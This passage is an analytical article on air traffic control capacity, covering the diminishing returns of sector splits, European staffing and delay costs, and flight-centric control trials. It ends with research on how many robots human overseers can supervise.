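The smallest sector in the northeastern data of Welch and colleagues belonged to the FAA's Boston center. It had a volume of 58 cubic nautical miles and a peak count of one aircraft. The paper does not give the sector's height, which strongly affects how long a flight would stay in it. If the sector were square and 10,000 feet high, it would be about 6 nautical miles wide, and an aircraft at 550 knots would cross it in 40 seconds. At a height of 1,000 feet, the lowest in the data, it would be about 19 nautical miles wide and take two minutes to cross.

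With either height, the 2007 equation gives a capacity of about one aircraft, the same as the observed peak. This match is weak support for the equation, since a nearly empty sector would also have a peak of one. An entry rate would be more informative for a space as small as the Boston sector, because a peak count of one could mean one flight an hour or a steady succession of them. Payne recommends peak aircraft counts for large sectors and entry counts for small ones.

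The FAA's thresholds at the time did not reflect such differences in size. Welch and colleagues found that the most common thresholds in the region were 15 or 16 aircraft, for sectors of almost any volume. In a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles, 16 aircraft would be packed more than ten times as densely as in the region's average sector. A high threshold for a small sector therefore does not show that its team could handle that much traffic.

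The Boston figure may also not describe a complete sector, because the database often listed only one of a sector's several modules. If that happened here, the team was responsible for more than 58 cubic nautical miles of airspace and may have been handling other aircraft when the count was one.

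## Capacity, staffing and cost after sectors were added

A control center that splits a sector needs another team of controllers, however little capacity the split adds. Researchers and planners in Europe have argued that each split adds less capacity than the one before, while the numbers of controllers and working positions rise by the same amount each time. If they are right, each added flight costs more than the last.

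Data support only half of this argument. The claim about capacity rests on the operational judgment that teams along the same flow have more to coordinate after a split, and that the airspace has to be large enough to divide. Planners expect splits to be easiest in large, uniform areas such as the north of Norway, Sweden and Finland, and hardest in Europe's crowded core, which covers western Germany, northeastern France, Belgium and the southern Netherlands. Sectors in the core are already small, and military and private flights mix with heavy airline traffic. *Determinants of Performance in European ATM* calls the diminishing gain a finding, but cites earlier work for the evidence.

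EUROCONTROL compares Europe's air navigation service providers, the organizations that run air traffic control, usually one per country. It records their costs, the flight-hours they handle and their sector-hours (one sector-hour is one sector open for one hour). Between 2011 and 2014, 24 of 37 providers changed the maximum number of sectors they could open, and almost half of all providers increased it at some point. Some of them did so without opening sectors for more hours in total, so a new sector does not always mean more controllers at work.

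Six providers kept the same maximum but changed their sector-hours. Excluding Macedonia, where traffic changed very sharply, the average cost per sector-hour tended to fall as the hours rose, because radar, buildings and administration cost much the same whether a sector is open or closed. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but if sector-hours get cheaper as a provider adds them, total costs can seem reasonable even while each new sector-hour adds less capacity.

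### Poland's ninth sector

In 2014 the Polish provider, PANSA, raised its maximum from eight sectors to nine. Sector-hours rose by almost 17% and total costs by 15%, but flight-hours grew by only 1.5%. The cost per flight-hour therefore rose by 13.5%.

This is good evidence about cost but almost no evidence about capacity, because flight-hours measure the traffic that came, which depends mainly on where and when airlines chose to fly. Even if the new sector had doubled the capacity of Polish airspace, flight-hours would have been the same if airlines had kept the same schedules. Annual totals also include nights and quiet afternoons, when an extra sector does not change how many flights get through.

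Each flight-hour cost more because PANSA had more sectors open with fewer aircraft in each. Cost per sector-hour fell by nearly 2%, but flight-hours per sector-hour fell by about 13%. If traffic had grown as fast as sector-hours, each flight-hour would have cost slightly less.

The ninth sector probably did not cause the whole 15% rise in costs either. In 2024, controllers accounted for about 36% of PANSA's costs, according to EUROCONTROL's *High-level Summary Report on Preliminary ACE 2024 Data* (2025). If the share was similar in 2014, paying for 17% more controller time would have raised total costs by about 6%. The rest must have come from other spending, some of which PANSA might have needed anyway.

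The average cost per flight also depends on when managers open a sector. It jumps when the sector opens, then falls as traffic fills the added capacity, and this pattern repeats with each split. The next table shows the effect for the invented region from the first section, assuming that each team costs €1,000 an hour.

| Teams | Capacity (flights per hour) | Cost per flight with one flight more than the previous capacity | Cost per flight when full |
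|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | €25 |
| 2 | 60 | €49 | €33 |
| 3 | 75 | €49 | €40 |
| 4 | 85 | €53 | €47 |

The jump from €25 to €49 would occur even if the second team added another 40 flights of capacity. Diminishing returns show only in the last column, where the cost at full capacity would stay at €25 if every team added 40 flights. A fair test therefore has to compare the airspace when full before and after the split, but the Polish figures cover only the year of the change.

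### Capacity by number of open sectors

The most direct evidence would be a list of capacities for the same block of airspace worked as one sector, then two, then three. European centers plan for such changes by dividing their airspace into small pieces, called elementary sectors, and combining them when traffic is light. Each arrangement that covers the whole airspace is called a configuration.

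In *Air Traffic Control Capacity Planning Under Demand and Capacity Provision Uncertainty*, Starita, Strauss and colleagues (2019) collected 173 configurations for 15 centers or groups of sectors, choosing those used most often in 2016. The table shows nine of the 15 and the total for all 15.

| Center or sector group | Elementary sectors | Most sectors open at once |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, upper airspace | 6 | 6 |
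| Karlsruhe East | 10 | 9 |
| Karlsruhe West | 10 | 8 |
| Maastricht, Brussels group | 8 | 6 |
| Maastricht, Hannover group | 12 | 7 |
| Budapest | 10 | 7 |
| Warsaw | 18 | 10 |
| Vienna | 26 | 12 |
| Bratislava | 27 | 5 |
| All 15 | 177 | 108 |

In the sample, only Geneva had a configuration that opened every elementary sector separately. The other centers kept some elementary sectors combined even in their busiest configurations. The last few splits may have added too little capacity to be worthwhile, or the centers may have lacked the traffic, controllers or working positions for them. Some elementary sectors may exist only so that managers can move a layer of airspace from one sector to another.

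The configurations have declared capacities, which are the limits that centers set on how many flights may enter each sector. The paper uses these limits in its calculations but prints only the numbers of sectors, so readers cannot work out from it how much capacity the second or third sector added. Payne told ICAO (2025) that the FAA calculates a similar value for each common combination of sectors. The closest published comparisons are still the FAA's planning values for Jacksonville and SKYbrary's illustrative example, and neither goes beyond two sectors.

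Even with a complete list, readers would have to convert its entry limits into flights. As with the Jacksonville figures, the gain from each split might reflect the planning formula more than the controllers.

Planners often avoid the problem by measuring capacity in sector-hours. In *Coordinated capacity and demand management in a redesigned Air Traffic Management value-chain* (2018), which takes this approach, capacity rises with the number of open sectors until a center reaches its maximum. Sector-hours are useful for budgets and rosters, but they don't show diminishing returns. Splitting a sector doubles its sector-hours even if the two halves together handle only 50% more flights than the original sector.

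### When more sector-hours stop saving money

Planning studies can still show what added sector-hours are worth to airlines. Starita, Strauss and colleagues, in *Coordinated Capacity and Demand Management in a Redesigned ATM Value Chain*, simulated two hours of traffic in an invented network of five providers, with 11 elementary sectors and up to 150 flights. About four-fifths of the flights were known in advance, and the rest varied from run to run. For each run, a program calculated which combination of open sectors, delays and reroutings had the lowest total cost. The table shows average results as providers made more sector-hours available.

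| Sector-hours available | Cost of delays and detours | Saving from the previous step | Extra cost of capacity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | €12,583 | – | – | €34,653 |
| 12 | €9,905 | €2,678 | €884 | €32,859 |
| 12.5 | €8,280 | €1,625 | €1,222 | €32,456 |
| 13 | €7,954 | €326 | €478 | €32,608 |
| 13.5 | €7,771 | €183 | €367 | €32,792 |
| 14 | €7,759 | €12 | €255 | €33,036 |
| 15 | €7,713 | €46 | €599 | €33,588 |

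The first extra half-hour of sector time saves about three times what it costs, and the second still saves more than it costs. After 12.5 sector-hours, each addition costs more than it saves.

The last sector-hours save little because few flights are left for which opening another sector would be cheaper than a short delay. Running the added sector for half an hour costs €650, but the program almost never opened it, so the average running cost of open sectors rises by only €5 between 13.5 and 14 sector-hours. The last hours would save little even if every new sector delivered its full capacity, so diminishing returns from splitting are not the cause.

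Where a provider adds the time matters as much as how much it adds. With 12 sector-hours in total, an extra half-hour for one of the outer providers saves the €2,678 in the table. For the central provider, it saves only €1,096 and costs €1,097. An extra sector could therefore look useless in a network-wide average because it was in the wrong place.

In the study based on the 15 real centers, doubling the unscheduled traffic roughly doubled the estimated saving from the same extra capacity. Starita and colleagues took flights from the busiest day of 2016, added random unscheduled ones and compared several staffing plans. Capacity cost €6,445 more in the most cautious plan than in the next most cautious. When the expected number of unscheduled flights arrived, the extra capacity cut the cost of delays and detours by €5,223, or 81 cents for every euro spent. When twice as many arrived, it saved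 €10,780, or €1.67 per euro. The margins of error for the two plans' total costs overlap, so the simulation doesn't establish which plan is cheaper.

Providers also leave some capacity unused on purpose, so a sector opened as a reserve will look underused on most days. The 2018 value-chain paper cites a provider that held back an estimated 5 to 10% of its capacity for flights that arrived at unexpected times or places. With better predictions, that provider could have saved about €45 million a year.

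### Fuller sectors and longer delays

The maximum number of open sectors in 29 European countries rose by 7% in 2024, and sector opening hours rose by 2%, according to *New EU report highlights need for greater investment*, a summary by CANSO, the trade association of air navigation service providers. The difference suggests that providers used the additional sectors mainly at peak times. Flights increased by 5.2%, so the average sector-hour handled about 3% more flights.

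This alone is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because the existing sectors may have had spare capacity and many flights had to wait. EUROCONTROL holds flights on the ground at their departure airports when a sector is about to receive too much traffic. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report (PRR) 2024* gives an average en route delay of 2.13 minutes per flight, the highest in decades, and attributes it to capacity shortages at a limited number of centers and to more bad weather.

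In the same year, controllers' productivity across Europe rose by 4.8%, to 0.98 flight-hours per controller-hour. This is the usual measure, and its "flight-hours" include a weighted count of takeoffs and landings. Total delay rose by 20.7%, to 29.6 million minutes. EUROCONTROL estimates that the delays cost airspace users €3.9 billion, more than providers spent on employing operational controllers.

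The next table uses the same preliminary data to compare five providers. Each provider's delay cost is the difference between its unit cost with and without delays.

| Provider, 2024 | Flight-hours per controller-hour | Controller cost per flight-hour | Delay cost per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht | 2.23 | €169 | €67 |
| Hungary | 1.25 | €102 | €1,138 |
| Germany | 1.03 | €267 | €337 |
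| Poland | 0.90 | €199 | €70 |
| France | 0.81 | €173 | €231 |
| European average | 0.98 | €155 | €173 |

The Maastricht center handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands and part of Germany, in the crowded core of European airspace. Its controllers handle more than twice as many flight-hours per hour worked as the European average. Controllers can therefore be productive in dense airspace, though the comparison favors Maastricht because it serves no airports and mostly handles aircraft in cruise. Its controllers also cost €375 an hour, against an average of €152, so their cost per flight-hour is slightly above average.

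Hungary shows that high productivity can be misleading. Its controllers were among the most productive in Europe, but delays made it the most expensive provider for airlines. Traffic was 15% higher than in 2019, and the provider had unforeseen staffing problems. When there are too few controllers, each one handles more flights, but other flights are delayed. Opening another sector would have lowered productivity but might well have saved airlines a lot of money.

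None of these figures measures the gain from adding a sector. Flight-hours per controller-hour equal the flight-hours in an average sector-hour divided by the number of controllers per open sector. This ratio can fall when a split adds little capacity, when traffic is weak, or when a provider puts three people in a sector instead of two.

Delays eased in 2025 even though traffic grew 4.1% to 11.12 million flights, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026). En route delay still averaged 1.7 minutes per flight, well above the European Union's target of 0.9. It was concentrated in a few places, with eight providers exceeding one minute per flight over the summer, according to EUROCONTROL's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025). France had the longest delays, at 3.6 minutes per flight, and well over half of that time was due to shortages of capacity and staff.

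### Sectors with nobody to open them

In many of these places, the center already had more sectors than it could open. EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report October 2025* (2025) links delays in the eastern sectors of the Marseille center to limited sector availability. In March 2026, a lack of staff also kept sectors closed in Seville while traffic was 4% higher than a year before, according to that month's issue of EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026). Time of day can also matter. FABEC's *Capacity Report* (2024), from the alliance of providers in the European core, notes that several centers had to open more sectors for the first flights of the morning. A late first flight can make the same aircraft late for the rest of the day.

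Delay statistics make this shortage hard to distinguish from a true limit on splitting. A delay recorded under "capacity" may mean that a sector was as small as it could usefully be, or only that nobody was free to split it. The statistics record other delays under "staffing", but in Marseille the closed sectors caused both kinds. *Effects of capacity sharing on delays and re-routings in European ATM*, by Künnen, Strauss and colleagues, attributes more than two-thirds of en route delay in 2019 to the two categories together. According to AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions*, an analysis by the airlines' association IATA found that they accounted for more than 70% of the €16.1 billion that provider-related delays cost between 2015 and October 2025.

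Recruiting and training a new controller takes between two and six years, and the controllers' federation IFATCA has put the average cost at about €600,000. In 2024 the number of new trainees in Europe rose by 12.6%, but the number of working controllers rose by only 1.4%. The European Commission expects better-organized training to let providers open more sectors for longer (*Single European Sky annual monitoring highlights persistent capacity shortages*, 2024). In Airline Economics (2025), EUROCONTROL recommended that providers both recruit controllers and increase the capacity of their sectors for summer 2026.

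Licensing makes the shortage worse because controllers qualify only for particular sectors, so spare staff in one center cannot open a sector in another. Künnen and colleagues simulated letting some controllers work across centers, using more than 30,000 flights from a busy day in September 2018 and 100 scenarios with different traffic, weather and staffing. When centers run by the same provider shared controllers, the cost of delays and detours fell by 17%, and total costs, including controllers, fell by 1.9%. When neighboring providers shared them too, the reductions were 23% and 2.7%.

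Only 2 to 3% of sector-hours had to be flexible for this to work. The simulation assumes that a controller with a broader license costs 10% more and can work another center's traffic from their own desk, which few can do today. Under those assumptions, much of the avoidable delay came from having controllers in the wrong place, and providers could reduce it without creating new sector boundaries.

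### Did any added sector pay in full?

A split yields its full gain if the new team adds as much capacity as the old one had. In recent European figures, the best candidate for such a gain is the summer of 2025. Traffic from June to August was 3% higher than a year earlier, but delay fell by 27%, from 5.4 minutes per flight to 3.9. CANSO's *Summer 2025* (2025) attributes the drop to better sector opening and staff rostering, among other measures. Delays recorded under "capacity" fell by 25%.

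Centers handled more flights with less delay that summer, so they had not reached a capacity limit. The improvement doesn't show that any split produced its full capacity gain, because the weather was better than in 2024, providers and airlines coordinated more closely, and CANSO does not separate the effect of opening sectors from these other factors. Opening an existing sector at the right hour is also different from dividing airspace more finely.

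However, a split can be worthwhile long before it fully pays for itself. A new sector staffed by two controllers for 12 hours a day, every day, needs 8,760 controller-hours a year. Europe's operational controllers averaged about 1,290 hours on duty in 2024, so the sector needs nearly seven of them, not counting breaks. At the average rate of €152 an hour, they cost about €1.3 million a year.

Delay costs about €132 a minute, according to the 2024 estimates. The new sector would cover its controllers' pay by preventing 28 minutes of delay a day, the average total for eight flights through French airspace in the summer of 2025. At the German pay rate of €276 an hour, it would have to prevent 50 minutes. If equipment, administration and other support grew in proportion, the European figure would rise from 28 to about 84 minutes.

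A busy center could reach any of these figures even if the new team added far less capacity than the other teams. A new sector could double local capacity and still lose money if flights there seldom wait.

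## Assigning controllers to flights instead of airspace

Every sector split adds a boundary that flights have to cross. Flight-centric control, also called sectorless control, adds teams without adding boundaries. Several teams share one large block of airspace, and each takes responsibility for particular flights from entry to exit. A flight needs a handoff only when it enters the block and when it leaves. Teams still have to coordinate when their flights conflict.

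Duong and colleagues proposed the idea in 2001. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has studied it since 2008, first with the German air navigation provider DFS and later with its Hungarian counterpart, HungaroControl.

### The case against ever smaller sectors

DLR (2011) warned that sectors cannot keep shrinking because smaller sectors mean more handoffs, leave less room to redirect aircraft and need more radio frequencies than are available. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A proposal for the future architecture of the European airspace* (2019) also concluded that splitting small, complex sectors further would add little or no capacity, based on much the same reasons rather than on measured capacities.

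The study also simulated traffic in 2035 under a high-growth forecast, using the existing airspace design with planned improvements. Delays averaged 8.5 minutes per flight, compared with 0.9 in 2017.

But the study estimated that sectors drawn along traffic flows, regardless of national borders, could handle the traffic expected in 2025 with about half a minute of delay per flight. That design needed slightly fewer sectors than Europe was already using. The study did not conclude that sectors in general had reached their limit. Flight-centric control came much later in the plan, in a phase ending in 2035, and the study listed it among the few proposals that would need further validation after the research program then under way.

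### How teams share the airspace

A new role, the allocator, decides which team takes each flight. *Feasibility and Benefits of Implementing Flight Centric ATC* (Gil, Vidaller and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of this in the upper airspace of the southern part of the Madrid center's area. The allocator assigns each flight between 20 and 5 minutes before it enters the airspace, using its route, its heading or the teams' workloads. Each team has an executive controller and a planner, equivalent to the radar controller and radar associate in an American sector. A supervisor can act as allocator, so the role does not always need an extra person.

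In flight-centric airspace, each controller has to watch an area much larger than a sector. Suppose ten controllers share 80 aircraft, with eight each. In a sector, eight aircraft form 28 pairs that could conflict. In flight-centric airspace, each of the eight could also conflict with any of the other 72 aircraft, which adds 576 pairs. The aircraft in most of these pairs are far apart, but no controller could check every pair by eye.

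Controllers therefore depend on software. In DLR's simulations, one tool compares planned flight paths and warns of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and another warns when a loss of separation is less than two minutes away. Controllers can also test a maneuver before giving the instruction. To reduce clutter, the Spanish system lets a controller select a flight and hide all traffic more than 25 or 50 nautical miles from it.

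When two teams' flights conflict, both teams need to know which of them must act. Otherwise both might turn their aircraft, or neither might. DLR's *The Sectorless ATM Concept* relies on fixed priority rules to determine which controller is responsible, so the controllers do not have to discuss it. In the Spanish simulation, the teams instead had to agree on a solution. The controllers asked for clearer rules about responsibility, and coordination suffered when they did not trust a colleague's solution.

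### How many conflicts involve two teams

Suppose the allocator assigns flights at random and in equal numbers to k teams. Take any two flights in conflict. Whichever team has the first, the chance that the same team also has the second is 1/k. The share of conflicts that involve two teams is therefore

1 − 1/k.

This comes to 50% with two teams, 75% with four and 94% with sixteen. The earlier estimate for square sectors was 22% with four and 42% with sixteen. Flight-centric control thus eliminates most handoffs but greatly increases the number of shared conflicts.

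If the teams take unequal fractions of the traffic, p₁ to pₖ, the share of conflicts that involve two teams becomes 1 − (p₁² + … + pₖ²). Two teams with 70% and 30% of the flights would share 42% of conflicts, compared with 50% under an equal split, but one team would have more than twice as many flights as the other.

Grouping flights sensibly should lower the share of conflicts that involve more than one team, but some groupings can raise it. In the Spanish simulation, the allocator divided the compass into two or three ranges and gave each team the flights that entered on headings within its range. This can produce more shared conflicts than random assignment, because aircraft flying in the same direction at the same speed never close on one another. Conflicts arise mostly between aircraft on different headings, which this method assigns to different teams. If headings are random and speeds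 equal, two equal ranges produce 64% shared conflicts and three produce 83%, against 50% and 67% with random assignment. If all traffic flew in two opposing streams and each team took one, every conflict would involve both teams.

Real traffic follows routes and varies in speed, so these percentages are only a guide. But they help explain why Gil and colleagues found many conflicts between teams and why the controllers disliked the method. The controllers suggested that the allocator use predicted conflicts, workload or exit points instead.

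An allocator who can predict conflicts can assign both flights to the same team. If this works for a fraction a of conflicts and the flights in the rest are assigned at random among k teams, the proportion of conflicts shared between two teams drops from 1 − 1/k to (1 − a)(1 − 1/k). With sixteen teams and a = 0.5, it would drop from 94% to 47%.

Chains of conflicts limit how far this approach can go. If flight A conflicts with B, and B with C, one team should handle all three, but it may then have too much work. In a high-traffic scenario for Hungary, 14 of the 67 conflicts inside the flight-centric area involved more than one conflict partner. Another limit is that the allocator has to assign each flight before it enters the airspace, and a storm or a pilot's request can later create conflicts that nobody predicted. In a larger airspace, each flight stays longer and its path can change more.

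Other researchers group whole streams of traffic. Jumad, Tominaga and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-centric air traffic control*, tested, with human controllers, a version that assigns flights on similar paths to the same controller. One controller then handles all the conflicts within a stream, but controllers still have to coordinate where their streams cross. Gerdes, Temme and Schultz, in *Dynamic airspace sectorisation for flight-centric operations*, also cluster flight paths, but use the clusters to draw new sectors around the traffic. This keeps each team's flights close together but requires handoffs between sectors.

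### Fewer handoffs against more shared conflicts

The table uses the 2007 workload model to give a rough estimate of how many aircraft the square block used earlier can hold at once under each arrangement. In this calculation, flight-centric teams handle each flight's handoff tasks only once for the whole block, and the allocator assigns flights at random. In both arrangements, 11% of conflicts also cross the block's outer edge. The calculation leaves out the "+1" in the conflict term because including it would unfairly penalize small sectors, so the sector figures are slightly higher than before.

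| Work on each conflict between two teams | Four sectors | Four flight-centric teams | Sixteen sectors | Sixteen flight-centric teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds, shared between the teams | 27 aircraft | 34 aircraft | 55 aircraft | 77 aircraft |
| 50 seconds for each team | 26 | 27 | 50 | 58 |
| 100 seconds for each team | 23 | 21 | 43 | 42 |

If shared conflicts take no extra work, sixteen flight-centric teams can handle 40% more aircraft than sixteen sectors. The advantage disappears if both teams spend 100 seconds on each shared conflict. Allocating flights so that half of the conflicts inside the block stay within one team could restore some of the advantage, letting sixteen teams handle 50 aircraft instead of 42 even if both teams still spend 100 seconds on each shared conflict.

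Even the most favorable row shows diminishing returns. One team can handle 13 aircraft, the next three add about 7 each, and the twelve after that add fewer than 4 each. Removing the boundaries between teams raises capacity, but each added team still contributes less because conflicts grow with the square of the traffic.

The comparison depends heavily on how long handoffs take. With Welch's 2015 value of only 3.2 seconds per handoff, sixteen flight-centric teams would handle 13% more aircraft than sixteen sectors in the first case, 3% fewer in the second and 14% fewer in the third. In DLR's own task times, Gerdes and colleagues allow 28 seconds for a cruising flight that arrives from another sector of the same center: 11 for the first call, 14 for initial monitoring and 3 for the flight strip. If these times are right, fewer handoffs would save a good deal of work, which would favor flight-centric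 teams.

The model also leaves out a benefit mostly unrelated to handoffs. Finck (2024) attributes the expected gain in capacity, with the same number of controllers, to a more even distribution of work. Suppose four sectors can each hold ten aircraft, and 12, 8, 5 and 3 aircraft are due to enter them. Two flights have to wait, although the sectors can hold 40 aircraft in total and only 28 are due. Four flight-centric teams could take seven each. Managers can get part of this benefit by moving sector boundaries or combining quiet sectors.

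Finck, Nevir and Kluenker (2022) developed the first workload model specifically for flight-centric control by adapting a model designed for sectors. An allocator needs such a model to balance workload across teams, because two flights can require very different amounts of work.

### Simulations over Spain and Hungary

The Spanish simulation is more useful for comparison because it included runs with conventional sectors. The provider ENAIRE and the technology company Indra ran it in October 2022 with twelve licensed controllers. They tested seven situations, including an emergency descent and a loss of radio contact, once with sectors and once with flight-centric control above about 36,500 feet, using the same traffic from summer 2019 in both runs.

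Under flight-centric control, the controllers resolved every conflict, but coordination took longer and made it harder to keep track of the traffic. Their workload did not fall significantly, and they found the allocation method acceptable but not entirely safe. Fuel use fell in three of the five routine situations, and Gil and colleagues considered this result promising but inconclusive.

The best result came from a separate staffing calculation, which used traffic from every day in July and August 2019. The researchers found that flight-centric control would have needed fewer controller-hours each day, even with an extra person as allocator. This is stronger evidence that the method saves staff time than that it raises capacity. The simulated controllers had no more traffic than in the sector runs, so the test does not show how much they could have handled.

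DLR's exercise for Hungary used heavier traffic but included no comparison with sectors. In *Performance Review of Non-Nominal Scenarios in a Validation Exercise*, Capiot, Martins and Weber describe runs with emergencies, a radio failure and a thunderstorm. Ten flight-centric controllers shared the airspace above about 32,500 feet, and five others worked the surrounding sectors. The medium-traffic scenario had 51 to 58 aircraft at a time and the high-traffic one 62 to 84, so the flight-centric controllers averaged at most about eight aircraft each.

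On a workload scale from 1 to 5, ratings in these runs averaged between 1.6 and 1.8. That suggests spare capacity, but Capiot and colleagues doubted that the ratings captured all the difficulties, and wanted a comparison with sector-based control. Each controller worked alone. *Feasibility study of Flight Centric Mode of Operations* (Martins, Finck and colleagues, 2019) had described an earlier trial of whether one person could do both the planner's and the executive controller's jobs. Eight aircraft per person is more than the model's small sectors hold per controller, but the airspace and tools differ too much for a fair comparison.

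Sharing the airspace had a clear advantage in emergencies. When an aircraft lost cabin pressure and had to descend, its controller could concentrate on that flight while the others moved their aircraft out of its way. In a sector, one team would have had to do both.

The thunderstorm caused much more trouble. Many aircraft changed course at once, and the software kept suggesting routes that didn't account for the storm. Some controllers let conflicts develop because they expected the other aircraft to turn away from the storm anyway. Five conflicts came within two minutes of a loss of separation with no earlier warning from the medium-term tool. Three controllers rated their awareness of the traffic as poor. With one team per area, a single controller could at least have planned all the nearby turns together.

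### Which airspace suits it

Gil and colleagues advise against using flight-centric control in dense traffic or for climbing or descending aircraft, and recommend simplifying routes so that fewer cross. This makes sense because doubling the traffic doubles the number of handoffs that flight-centric control avoids but quadruples the number of conflicts, most of which involve two teams. The method therefore works best where conflicts are rare, which is often where sectors already have capacity to spare. It may reduce staffing needs there without relieving Europe's worst bottlenecks.

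The ATM Master Plan is more optimistic, describing flight-centric control as an option for airspace of high and very high complexity if controllers have advanced tools and aircraft can choose their routes freely. The main disagreement is still whether the tools can make up for the extra conflicts.

Controllers may also lose some of the benefit of local knowledge. A sector controller learns where routes cross and where aircraft usually climb, and must practice there regularly to stay qualified, for example 30 hours every six months. A flight-centric controller has to learn a much larger area. In the Hungarian exercise, none of the ten controllers knew the airspace, yet they managed the traffic after a day and a half of training. This is encouraging, though mistakes matter less in a simulation than in real traffic. The Spanish controllers thought knowing the airspace and equipment better would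 have improved their results.

Radio frequencies also remain a problem, because each team needs one that works across the whole area. The pilots of two conflicting aircraft may be on different frequencies, so neither can hear the instructions given to the other.

### From simulation to operation

Recent work has focused on preparing the concept for use. CORDIS's *Flight-centric air traffic management for a busy sky*, a page in the European Union's research database, describes a project to complete the concept's validation for medium-density traffic across Europe, with two more exercises planned. Open questions included how to allocate flights, how to switch between sectors and flight-centric control, what to do if the system fails, and how to manage with the available radio frequencies.

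*Daily Memo* (Warwick) reports that the project's simulations showed potential to raise capacity and reduce workload, and describes a new DLR display that helps controllers detect and resolve conflicts. *Flight Centric ATC* (Finck, Weber and Korn, 2025) estimates that a single flight-centric airspace across Europe would have needed fewer controllers on July 5, 2019, one of the busiest days in European aviation history. Such a system would require countries to share airspace, controllers and legal responsibility.

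The project has also drafted proposals for technical standards and for ways to comply with European safety rules. No provider appears to use flight-centric control for everyday traffic yet. Researchers are still discussing its purpose. CORDIS's *Flight Centric ATC Project* lists a 2026 paper by DLR researchers on whether flight-centric control is a new way for controllers to work or mainly a step toward highly automated control.

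## Adding human overseers to fleets of robots and AI agents

People who supervise robots or AI agents often work like flight-centric controllers, each watching and correcting particular machines instead of covering an area. As a fleet grows, its owner has to add overseers or give each one more to watch. If doubling the overseers doubles the fleet they can supervise, the losses from splitting sectors do not apply.

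### When capacity grows in proportion

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle "fan-out". Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, give the basic formula:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the overseer needs to restore that performance. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can rotate among ten robots.

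Two people could then supervise 20 robots, and ten people 100, as long as the robots work independently and each one keeps the same overseer. Wang, Lewis and Chien note in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* that each additional independent robot adds its own demand for attention to the total. Because overseers in this simple case don't hand off robots or need to consult each other, the tenth overseer adds as much capacity as the first.

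Robots that depend on one another are much harder to supervise. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people steered robots that had to push a box together, and two robots took up all of one person's attention. A simulation by other researchers showed a similarly steep rise in difficulty when several people controlled robots that had to cooperate.

The comparison with sectors also depends on where the added robots work. Splitting a sector adds teams and traffic to a fixed volume of airspace. But a delivery company that expands to a second city doubles its airspace along with its drones and overseers. Its drones are no closer together than before, so the sector results give no reason to expect the second group of overseers to achieve less than the first.

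### One overseer or two with the same robots

Whetten and colleagues had 48 participants search a simulated site for explosives, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six robots that could detect bombs inside buildings. The others had those six plus eight more that swept the ground outside for mines. Partners saw the same map and could message each other, but nobody assigned them roles. A robot that received contradictory commands followed the latest one.

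| Result after 20 minutes | One overseer | Two overseers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs found with six robots | 5.0 | 7.1 | 42% |
| Mines found with 14 robots | 28 | 30.5 | 9% |
| Robots in active use, out of six | 3.5 | 4.4 | 26% |

The second overseer thus added much less than the first. But with only eight people or pairs in each group, the drop in bombs found per person could be due to chance, so the bomb results are compatible with a full doubling. The mine results reflect what Whetten and colleagues call "task diffusion". Most mines lay near the entrances to buildings, and once the overseers had cleared those, the rest were scattered and hard to find. They call the related problem in the bomb search "task saturation", where five buildings did not offer enough work for more robots to speed up the search.

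The pairs also had time to spare. A simulated commander asked questions throughout the search, and with 14 robots each member of a pair answered 42% more of them than a person working alone. Their ratings of mental activity were 36% lower. Because the pairs had no more robots than the individuals, the experiment measured how much more work two people got out of one fleet, not whether they could have supervised twice as many robots. Quiet sectors present the same difficulty, since it is hard to judge their capacity from low traffic.

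Some pairs gained by dividing the work by type. The partner who found more mines averaged 26 and the other 4, and pairs that specialized more in mine-sweeping tended to find more mines (correlation 0.89). Specializing this way reduces the need to coordinate, but it may also have been easier for pairs who already worked well together.

Whetten and colleagues then simulated how spare time could help overseers. Two overseers with five robots each achieved more than one fully loaded overseer with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% from the pair's performance for communication. The pair could return to each robot before its performance fell to the minimum. A second overseer may therefore improve a fleet's performance without adding robots, although the size of the benefit depends on the assumed 20% deduction and on how quickly an unattended robot's performance declines.

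### Separate fleets and shared fleets

Michael Lewis, Huadong Wang, Katia Sycara and others ran experiments at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University on how to organize two overseers. The simulated robots searched a damaged office building for victims. In earlier tests, people who had to both plan routes for 12 robots and look for victims were at or beyond their limit. The researchers therefore gave pairs 24 robots, either as two separate sets of 12 or as one shared fleet.

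Neither arrangement was consistently better. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) found that pairs with separate fleets searched a slightly larger area but found no more victims. A later experiment also varied whether people or software planned the robots' routes. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) called the effects of team organization "equivocal". *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and Chien, 2011) reported that automatic route planning improved performance but might leave overseers less aware of each robot's situation.

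Wang and colleagues looked more closely at 30 pairs with shared fleets. Pairs with automatic route planning found an average of 15.9 victims, compared with 12.3 for pairs that planned the routes themselves. Given no instructions on how to divide the work, 11 pairs controlled all 24 robots jointly, 12 split them into two sets and seven mixed the two approaches. The joint pairs found more victims than the split pairs, but eight of the 11 joint pairs had automatic planning, compared with three of the 12 split pairs, so the planning software may explain much of the difference. When the analysis accounted for this, joint pairs still did better on one measure, the number of victims found per square meter searched.

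Sharing also caused confusion. Pairs with a shared fleet deleted nearly half of the victim markers they placed on the map, compared with about 16% when each person had their own robots. Some deletions corrected real errors, but others probably removed duplicates created when both people marked the same victim.

*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, makes the comparison with air traffic control explicit. Each of 24 pairs supervised 24 self-navigating robots in three 25-minute sessions. Half of the pairs divided the robots into two sets of 12, an arrangement called "sector", and the other half shared all 24, which was called "pool".

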